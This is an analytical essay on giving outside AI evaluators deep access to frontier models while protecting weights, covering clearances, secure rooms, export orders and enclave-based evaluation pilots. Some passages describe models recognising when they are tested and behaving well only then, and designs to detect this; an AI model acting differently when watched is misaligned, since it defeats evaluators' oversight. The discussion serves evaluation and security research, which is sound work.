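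Some evidence suggests that developers can increasingly find faults without outside help. Anthropic compared its own automated attack system with the outsiders who had tried to break its biological-weapons filters for a reward. It reports that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran this test on itself, and the test concerned filters, not the protection of weights. But if the same becomes true of computer security, outside reviewers will be less useful for finding faults and more useful for checking the company's claims.

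An evaluator who never examines computer security can still affect it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy matched security measures to a model's capabilities and committed the company to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. Under such a policy, an evaluator who missed a dangerous capability could leave the weights with weaker protection than they needed. Tests of dangerous capabilities can therefore reduce the risk of theft, but only if the developer tightens its security in response.

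### Safeguards from other industries

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the remaining risk with measures that are routine elsewhere. A developer can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and log every file they open. If evaluators have to visit, the developer can screen them beforehand, escort them, and let them read sensitive documents only in a special room. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

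Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. They also cite American financial auditors, who must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. They argue that with similar enforcement, AI auditors might be no more likely to leak than a developer's own employees.

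These comparisons show that outsiders can inspect sensitive things on a large scale, but the inspections rely on laws and treaties that have no real equivalent for AI evaluators. Casper and colleagues admit that, without outside legal structures, it is unclear whether developers could get visiting auditors to follow the rules as reliably as employees do. Non-disclosure agreements work mainly by threatening punishment afterwards, which does little good once the weights have been stolen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place. It is more plausible that safeguards will cover the remaining risk in future than that they do so now.

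Safeguards are least effective against what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people who review several companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical know-how, from one to another. An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers doesn't prevent this. Outside-the-box access increases the risk because it reveals source code and training methods, which a competitor would like to know about. The small number of evaluators also adds to the risk, because the same few people see inside several companies.

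Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. These would delay an evaluator who wanted to join a rival, but would not help with one who works for two developers at once. A developer could insist on separate teams, or withhold its most valuable methods, as Anthropic does with its architecture. Either choice is a drawback of wider access, because it makes evaluations more expensive or less thorough.

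### Is security a pretext?

Some advocates of access suspect that developers raise security concerns to avoid being examined. Casper and colleagues accept that developers may sincerely fear leaks, but note that a thorough audit could also expose poor performance or careless risk management, and lead to legal liability. They cite Google's lobbying over the AI Act in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was arguing for limits on access, but its argument, at least as they quote it, was about which method works best and did not mention security.

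Developers' conduct gives somewhat better grounds for suspicion. They accept the risk of running their models in other companies' data centres when it brings in customers. They have also given evaluators very little time. Fear of theft can hardly explain this, because someone who can only query a model is not much more dangerous after four weeks than after one. But short tests also have an innocent explanation. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up employees' time and can delay a release.

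A good deal of evidence also counts against the charge that companies cite security only to avoid scrutiny. RAND, which has no product to protect from embarrassment, recommends strict limits on access to weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let evaluators' staff into their companies, and Anthropic committed to proposing by 15 December 2026 how governments could support deeper access. A company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do this unless it expected to control what the evaluators saw.

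The advocates have interests of their own. Apollo Research and METR would both benefit from wider access. Apollo staff helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues, and staff of both organisations helped write the one by Brundage and colleagues. Casper is also an author of all three of the main papers that make this case, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be. None of this makes their arguments wrong, just as a developer's fear of embarrassment doesn't make theft unlikely.

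A developer's motives are easier to judge from the access it offers than from the reasons it gives. If it refuses to hand over a copy of the weights but allows deep testing on its own premises, security is a believable reason for the refusal. If it also refuses supervised testing, or insists on approving the evaluator's conclusions, it is probably protecting something other than the weights.

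## The view that evaluators need clearances and cleared facilities

Some people accept that evaluators need deep access to a model, but doubt that a contract and an ordinary background check will stop a foreign intelligence service from placing or recruiting someone on the team. They think evaluators with the deepest access to frontier models should go through the system governments already use for outsiders who handle dangerous secrets, or something close to it. Under that system, governments investigate each person, approve each organisation and building, and prosecute people who leak. The main proposals ask for only parts of this system, and some of them aim to prevent something other than theft.

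### What the proposals would protect

A clearance is hardest to avoid when the test itself is secret. An evaluator testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are right, and some of those answers are classified.

US policy has moved towards classified tests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that creates classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), and a government review period before a model's release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The threshold for which models the order covers is also classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Evaluators without clearances may therefore be unable to run these tests, or even to learn whether the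 order covers a model.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and give some "trusted partners" early access too. The framework should set rules on insider risk, cybersecurity and nondisclosure. But *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether the partners need clearances.

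CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that should support testing in classified environments, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Scale AI, a company that sells evaluations, wants the government to choose the risks and third-party evaluators to test for them. If those risks involved classified knowledge, Scale AI's staff would need clearances as well.

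Classified testing could also create a new copy of the model. Officials cannot send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server, so they may need the model to run on machines approved for classified material. Those machines are probably much better protected than a nonprofit's, but they would still be another place to steal the weights from.

In *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish focus on protecting the weights themselves. They think that limiting auditors to an API would prevent leaks but make audits too shallow. They would rather auditors worked with the full model inside a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility, the kind of room governments use for intelligence material). Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, the room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices.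 Auditors could do whatever they liked with the model inside the room, but would find it very hard to take the model out.

As a less strict measure, Volkov and colleagues suggest a laptop that has no USB ports or printer and only connects to the developer's systems. An auditor could then take away little more than what they read on the screen. Neither idea, as they describe it, requires the auditor to hold a clearance. They propose securing the place and the equipment but leave open how to choose the auditors.

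In their RAND report, Mitch and colleagues focus on people and suggest that the government could extend security clearances to AI company employees in sensitive roles, even if their work is unrelated to a federal contract. They don't discuss evaluators, but an embedded evaluator may sit beside those employees and use some of the same systems, so it would be odd to vet the employees and not the evaluator.

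Hurel and colleagues make the clearest link between clearance and evaluators' access, suggesting tiers of access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation". However, they list this as a defence against weaponisation, meaning the use of a model's dangerous abilities to do harm. Their measures against model theft include screening evaluators' staff, logging their sessions and using protected hardware, but not formal clearance. A developer could also follow their suggestion by matching access to the scope of each test, without considering clearance.

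### How a person gets a clearance

In the United States, a government agency or a company already approved for classified work must sponsor each candidate for a clearance and show that the job requires access to classified information. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record.

In most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates. It checks the answers against official and financial records and, for a Top Secret clearance, sends investigators to interview the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the candidate. Debts and relatives abroad matter partly because a foreign intelligence service could use them as leverage. A successful candidate is allowed to see only the material the job requires.

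ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives DCSA's average times for contractors' staff in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ran from April to June:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that the totals two quarters earlier were 156 and 227 days, excluding the slowest 10% of cases. The final decision now takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the delay.

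Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts investigations at 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. These figures cover only the investigation stage and the fastest 90% of cases. They also cover the whole government, and ClearanceJobs points out that large numbers of military recruits make such averages less representative of contractors' experience. An evaluator should expect times closer to the contractors' figures.

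The backlog has also grown again, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000. None of the statistics is very reliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers on a job board, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. A third of that data was off by more than 20%.

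A new Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, while Apollo planned to spend four months at OpenAI and the government's window is 30 days. An evaluator that sought clearances only after being offered access would therefore miss the test, so evaluators would have to keep cleared staff ready.

Two practices can shorten the wait for cleared staff. The first is for agencies to let people start work on a preliminary decision, based on their forms, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the workers who go through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision. This is sensible for most jobs, because an agency can remove someone if the full investigation turns up a problem, but it is less sensible for someone who could copy a model in their first week. The second is to hire people who already have clearances,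 since the Department of War can accept an existing one within about two days. That helps an evaluator hire former officials, but it doesn't help if the evaluator wants a particular machine-learning researcher who doesn't have one.

Britain's system is similar, and candidates also need a sponsor. UK Security Vetting, a government body, handles the two main levels of clearance. A Security Check, for regular access to SECRET material, covers criminal, credit and Security Service records. Developed Vetting, for TOP SECRET, adds a long personal interview, a closer look at finances, and interviews with people who know the candidate. Vetting officers normally expect about five years' residence in the UK for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because they cannot easily check a candidate's history abroad.

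### Why most nonprofits cannot get approval

In the United States, an organisation that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance, even if its employees already hold personal clearances. To get one, it must find a sponsor with a real need to share classified information, appoint a security officer, sign a security agreement, have its senior managers cleared, and disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence. The government doesn't charge contractors for the clearances, but the organisation pays for its own security staff, training and secure rooms.

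A facility clearance approves an organisation, not necessarily its building. A contractor that wants to keep classified papers or computers on its own premises needs further approval, and a SCIF must meet a separate, stricter standard. Britain also approves companies' sites for contracts involving SECRET material or above, and it too requires a sponsor.

An evaluator can get clearances even if it is a nonprofit. RAND is a nonprofit and does classified work for the US government. But an evaluator that works only with AI companies has no government contract, and so no officially recognized need to see classified information. Its need to inspect a company's model weights doesn't count, because the weights are a trade secret rather than a state secret, even though they may be worth billions of dollars.

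A developer with a facility clearance could sponsor an evaluator as a subcontractor, but only for work that involved classified information. Otherwise, the government would have to hire the evaluator or create the new route that Mitch and colleagues describe for developers' employees. Hiring is simpler because it needs no new rules, but it would make the evaluator less independent of the government. Much of a nonprofit's value lies in being able to tell the public things that neither the government nor the developer wants to say.

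### Vetting without a clearance

Mitch and colleagues also describe two lighter schemes. In one, the government would carry out only the most relevant parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services. It would give the results to the company, which would decide whom to trust. The scheme could cover foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures before it could begin the checks.

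In the other scheme, the company would submit a list of names and a government agency would pass or fail each person. American port workers already go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants used to check their staff against a terrorist watchlist, and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Mitch and colleagues warn that innocent people can fail because of out-of-date records, and that a search for spies and terrorists may miss an employee who is careless or wants money.

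Evaluators would probably benefit most from combining commercial screening with a pass-fail government check. A screening firm can confirm someone's identity, job history, convictions and debts within the limits of employment law, but it can't find out whether an intelligence agency has seen that person meeting a foreign handler. The government could answer that one question without investigating everything else or revealing how it knew. But someone who failed by mistake would struggle to challenge the result.

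Developers have begun to run their own vetting schemes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber checks the identity of security researchers before giving them more permissive models, though Hurel and colleagues note that it covers only cybersecurity. They also suggest that evaluators should pass an assessment of their own security before they get access. Neither a clearance nor a pass-fail check would provide that assessment.

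Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation field set up an accreditation programme for auditing organisations, with tiers of certification. They also want a separate "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. These bodies would mainly guarantee the quality of audits, but could add security requirements to the higher tiers. Accreditation would suit nonprofits better than a facility clearance does, because it would not require a government contract. However, an accreditation body would have no access to intelligence files, so it would still need the government's help to find a spy.

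### Nationality and export rules

A full US clearance requires citizenship, with narrow exceptions. Export law separately limits access by nationality. It treats the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", and the company needs a licence if the law controls that technology for the person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Letting someone inspect controlled source code can count as a release, so the rule could apply to an embedded evaluator who never receives a file.

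So far, these rules have barely covered model weights. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A year later, Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were still not subject to export restrictions.

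That changed on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic said the government had ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to NTD's *Anthropic Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to establish every user's nationality.

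The government has not published the order, so its exact legal basis is uncertain. According to Just Security, Commerce probably used its power to "inform" a company privately that a particular activity requires a licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but had never before sent one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. The order thus stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

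The order does not seem to have been about theft. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to get around the models' safeguards, a problem the company considered minor and common to other models. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic also argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

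The order went much further for evaluators than any of the clearance proposals, which mostly concern people who work with weights, classified tests or dangerous abilities. It applied to anyone who sent a query. On the reported terms, a British official at AISI with the highest British clearance would have needed American permission to ask Mythos 5 a question, and so would a foreign member of METR's staff in California. Because such letters are private, an evaluator might learn of one only when its access stopped working.

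A nationality rule is quick to apply but a poor way to find thieves, because it excludes a careful British expert but not an American who needs money. It makes more sense for keeping a technology from other countries, but only if the evaluator would receive the technology, and someone who only queries a model receives little of it.

### Would clearances prevent theft?

People with clearances sometimes leak secrets. Edward Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of the NSA's digital files in 2013. Ten years later, Jack Teixeira, a cleared member of the Air National Guard, posted military secrets in online chat groups. He had copied out some of the text and taken other documents home to photograph.

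Defenders of clearances can reasonably reply that nobody expects vetting to catch everyone, and that the better question is how much it reduces the risk. The government now runs continuous vetting, which checks official records for signs of trouble after someone starts work. Vetting may also deter people who know they would fail.

Nobody knows how likely AI evaluators are to leak model weights, but Sella Nevo's illustration about trust in employees offers a way to reason about the risk. Suppose that each of six embedded evaluators has full read access to the weights and is 98% likely never to leak them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If vetting halves each person's risk, the chance falls to about 6%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that hackers steal the weights through the evaluators' computers. The combined chance is then about 16% without vetting and 11%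 with it. Vetting helps, but hacking then accounts for nearly half of the remaining risk, and more thorough vetting would not reduce the risk from hacking.

A facility approval deals with only part of this problem, because it protects the systems that hold classified information but not necessarily the office network where an evaluator keeps its API keys and unclassified notes. Since weights aren't classified, an evaluator could have an approved room and still store a model on an ordinary server. The developer would have to require by contract that all work with the weights be done on the approved system. Government agencies with cleared staff and approved buildings have also suffered serious breaches.

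A cleared facility may protect model weights better than a clearance does. Teixeira could steal classified text by copying it out, but a terabyte of weights is far too large to take that way. If a SCIF's computers have no usable ports and no outside connection, even a determined insider would struggle to remove a model. Snowden was able to take digital files in bulk, which shows that securing the computers matters as much as securing the room. Neither measure does much to protect algorithmic insights, which an evaluator can remember.

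A clearance would not make the threat of prosecution a stronger deterrent either. The laws against leaking state secrets apply to certain kinds of information, and a private company's weights don't become covered because an evaluator holds a clearance. An evaluator who stole weights would face the same trade secret and economic espionage laws with or without one.

### Fewer evaluators and less publication

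Mitch and colleagues warn that clearance requirements could shut out many of the foreign-born researchers AI companies depend on. The effect on evaluators could be worse because there are so few of them. An organisation with 50 staff might have only two or three people who can analyse a model's activations. If one was a foreign national and another was still waiting for a clearance, the organisation might be unable to do that work.

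Supporters of clearances can answer that only the deepest access needs such strict rules, and that everyone else could continue to query the model. A team could also divide the work, with cleared members examining the most sensitive material and their colleagues running the other tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar split for audit teams. Dividing the work would keep more experts involved, but the cleared members could not always discuss the evidence with the colleagues best able to interpret it.

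Secure rooms also slow auditors down, which means fewer tests when an auditor has only a week with a model. Volkov and colleagues don't know whether working in a SCIF would make an auditor 20% less productive or cut output by a factor of two or even ten. They believe SCIFs could easily be worth the money in universities and cities with many AI researchers, but they leave the detailed costs to later work. A university SCIF with enough computing power to run a frontier model could let academics study models that developers would never send them. This is probably the best argument that strict security could widen access, though somebody would still have to pay for the rooms and persuade developers to use them.

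Evaluators' ability to publish is harder to protect. Evaluators with clearances can still write about unclassified work, but those who ran a classified benchmark could not publish the questions, and perhaps not the score. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. This is a reasonable way to protect dangerous details, but readers would have to trust whoever decided what to remove, much as they already have to trust OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

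Requiring clearances would also give the government power over evaluators, because it can withdraw the clearances. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended those of Krebs's colleagues at the security firm SentinelOne. An evaluator whose work depended on clearances might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the White House. Developers also have disputes with the government. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security reports speculation that the June order singled the company out again.

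One way to limit this power would be to require clearances only for tests that use classified material, and to use secure rooms and lighter vetting for work with the weights. Evaluators without clearances could then study most of a model's behaviour and publish what they found. They still could not report on tests related to nuclear weapons, so the public would have to rely on the government's account of those.

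## The view that evaluators can inspect a model without holding it

People who favour a technical solution want evaluators to test a model that stays on somebody else's machine, under controls that stop the weights from leaving. If those controls work, an evaluator's weak office network or dishonest employee matters much less.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that academics now broadly agree that secure infrastructure can make deeper access to models possible, although some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency remain. The need for such access is also growing. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so evaluators who can only read text may not notice.

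### Working on the developer's premises

In the simplest design, the evaluator's staff work in the developer's offices and on its computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and take no files home. After seeing a result, they can run a follow-up test within minutes, without asking anyone to approve their code.

Developers use this design only occasionally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems, but that on-site evaluation is common in fields such as nuclear power.

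An evaluator working on the developer's premises who can run any program on the weights can write one that copies them, so the developer still has to limit what the machine can send out. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators already get direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but that this access tends to go only to those with a close relationship to the developer, such as people who work as its employees. They don't name any of these evaluators, so the claim is hard to check, but it suggests that some evaluators have more direct access to weights than public descriptions imply.

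The design is also hard to extend to many evaluators. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that arrangements for outside researchers typically require long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on the questions they can ask. A developer can also see what evaluators do on its computers, which is a problem if the test is secret.

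### Sending the evaluator's code to the model

In a remote-code design, the evaluator sends a program to the developer, whose staff read it, run it and return only approved results. The program can do things an ordinary API does not allow, such as searching the training data. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without seeing it, has developed an open-source library called PySyft for this purpose.

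OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, a research group that hosted a private training dataset of over 200,000 documents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset covered three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI supplied mock data with the same structure but invented contents. The evaluator wrote a keyword search, tested it on the mock data and submitted it. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, inspected the roughly 60 it flagged, and released only a summary.

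The search found 79% of the documents about a soil bacterium but only 57% of those about influenza, and most of the documents it flagged for influenza were false alarms. The organisers could measure these errors because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator studying a real developer's data would not know what the search had missed, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a method's accuracy before they send it. OpenMined left for later work the question of how to prove that the developer had run the right code on the right data.

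An earlier pilot used a company's real data. According to Beers and Toner, researchers sent code to the video site Dailymotion in 2023 to test whether its algorithm favoured suggestive videos. They found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive ones, without ever seeing the data. The company could refuse any question, as in OpenMined's other early trials.

This design protects the developer better than the evaluator, which has to show its code to the organisation it is testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to define the privacy problem. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem exists if the two overlap (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual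 if the evaluator's secrets also overlap with what the owner needs to know (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅). For example, an evaluator may need to see activations that the owner considers secret, while the owner wants to read test code that the evaluator keeps secret to prevent anyone from training the model to pass.

An evaluator's need for secrecy can affect the risk of theft, because an evaluator that cannot hide its questions on the developer's servers has a reason to ask for a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model for this purpose.

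### One test inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets two organisations combine their secrets on a machine that neither can see inside. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cloud companies already offer virtual machines with this protection, and developers no longer have to write custom software for them.

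The most ambitious proposal is *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It combines enclaves with two other components. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would give evaluators a standard way to get information about the model's internal computations without seeing its raw parameters. A "governed egress pipeline", or export filter, would control which results leave, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. The paper calls this "de facto glass-box" evaluation, which is close to the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described.

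Suppose that an evaluator wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. With the ICML paper's components added to the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test might go like this:

1. The developer supplies a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one. The evaluator uses it to write code that compares the model's activations on test prompts and ordinary prompts, finds the pattern that marks a test, suppresses that pattern and runs the prompts again.
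2. One side starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The processor signs the fingerprints with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
3. Both sides check this signed report, known as an attestation. The manufacturer's certificate shows that it came from a genuine chip, and a random number from whoever is checking shows that it is new. If the software is open source and always builds identically, anyone can rebuild it and compare fingerprints.
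4. Both sides upload their code, and each approves the other's. Either can black out secret parts if a checking tool confirms that those parts only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The developer sends the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, which decrypts them only in its protected area. The key that protects the enclave's memory disappears when the enclave shuts down.
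6. The code runs, and the export filter releases only what the two sides agreed on. In this case that might be two percentages, showing how often the model misbehaved with the pattern intact and with it suppressed.

The evaluator would learn something it could not learn from an ordinary API, but would still have nothing that helps to build a copy of the model.

The ICML paper presents a formal threat model (a statement of who might attack and what they can do), analyses the remaining risks, and offers three ways to deploy the system. Each distributes trust differently, so that more developers might take part. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the instrumentation layer is a concrete design that somebody still has to build and test. The claim that the system limits extraction therefore rests on reasoning about the design, and the paper recommends a small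 pilot facility.

### How much slower the tests run

Protected hardware adds little overhead in ordinary use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's version adds under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

Reading activations costs more. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank with a design much like the ICML paper's, measured the cost on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report the results for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the secure hosting. The protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use, but by 33.4% when the evaluator's software was reading activations. They give fuller timings for what appears to be another model:

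| Software | Ordinary hardware | Protected hardware | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, normal mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Standard, one operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With tools that read activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

In normal mode, the software records the GPU's operations once and then replays them with a single instruction for each token. A replay skips the code that copies out activations, so the evaluator's tools have to turn recording off. The CPU then sends hundreds of instructions for each token over an encrypted link, and the encryption delays each one. The middle row shows that nearly all of the slowdown comes from turning recording off rather than from the tools themselves.

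The percentages understate the total slowdown. Reading activations on protected hardware took almost five times as long as ordinary use on unprotected hardware (2.168 seconds against 0.445). But the tools for reading activations would slow the model by about 3.5 times on any machine, with or without the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could keep most of the model in normal mode and use the slow mode only for the layers under inspection. The delay seems a weak reason to refuse this kind of access, though an evaluator with a week to work would notice it.

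### What the pilots tested

Pilots have tried different parts of these designs, often with stand-ins for the secrets:

| Pilot | Secrets at stake | What the evaluator did | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Data on real recommendations | Sent code for review | No language model |
| EleutherAI | A private training dataset | Sent code for review | No proof of an honest run |
| Anthropic and the UK's AISI, 2024 | None; both sides used public stand-ins | Ran questions in an enclave | Evaluator could see the model's architecture |
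| Google with AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Google's weights and the evaluators' prompts | Ran prompts in an enclave | No inspection of the model's internals |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | None; the model was open-weight | Read activations in an enclave | No secret weights |

The 2024 pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and AISI used five rows from a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the work.

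Google's pilot was the first of these to put both sides' real secrets in an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had seen, from a benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

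This was an achievement, but it shows little about model theft. The evaluators sent prompts and read answers without seeing the weights, which they could also have done through an API. The main benefit was hiding the prompts from Google. Even that required some trust in Google, because AVERI accepted some proprietary code it could not inspect, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

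The model was also small enough to run on one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The one-terabyte model in RAND's example would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues want to move to large clusters next, but they warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Pour Demain's test ran on eight chips, so size alone probably doesn't rule out the approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for secure evaluations were one to four years away.

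None of these pilots let an evaluator inspect the internals of a model whose weights were secret. Such access would do the most to reduce the need for copies, but it still exists only as a design.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them visit sites whose owners have legitimate secrets. Under a practice called managed access, inspectors check the site while the host keeps unrelated secrets covered.

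The text published by the US State Department lets a host country tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must consider the host's proposals for protecting secrets and be as unintrusive as they can while doing their job effectively and on time. An inspector can therefore check whether a factory makes a banned chemical without learning how it makes its other products. An export filter applies the same idea to a model.

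The comparison with chemical weapons inspections is weaker in two respects. A chemical inspector knows roughly what to look for, so the host can often separate out what is relevant, whereas the same activations in an AI model might reveal both a dangerous ability and a valuable design. A developer could also swap one model for another in minutes, while a chemical plant is hard to replace overnight. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules also include securing the site and monitoring its exits, according to the US State Department.

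The treaty also binds the countries that join it, whereas developers in the early OpenMined pilots could refuse any request. Beers and Toner claim that owners of AI models can no longer use security as a conclusive excuse for refusing requests, and suggest laws that would require owners to cooperate with important research. The claim about security was premature in 2025, when the only enclave test with an AI company had involved GPT-2, but it will be harder to dismiss if a pilot with secret weights and white-box tools succeeds.

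### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that let someone with access to a server break the protection of widely used enclave hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that recent products have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that it is unclear how well current hardware would withstand attackers, and that new chips could be necessary. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that enclave technology is "not sufficient on its own" to secure an entire system.

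The risk of model theft depends largely on who keeps the machine. If it sits in the developer's data centre, the people who can touch it are mostly people the developer already trusts near its weights, so the enclave adds little risk of theft. The evaluator faces more risk there, because the developer might read its questions or forge the attestation. If the evaluator or a third party keeps the machine, a physical attack could expose the weights.

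A developer worried about theft should therefore host the enclave itself, and the evaluator would then need another assurance, such as the right to inspect the machine. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach to checking AI computations. It requires guards, access controls and inspections, and avoids relying on any chip that both sides have to trust.

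### Secrets in the results

Even approved results can reveal something about a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive. A dishonest evaluator could also hide internal data in a result that looks harmless. The filter therefore has to restrict both the form and the amount of output. How much output would amount to theft can be calculated. A large file of raw activations has plenty of room for hidden data, while two percentages have almost none.

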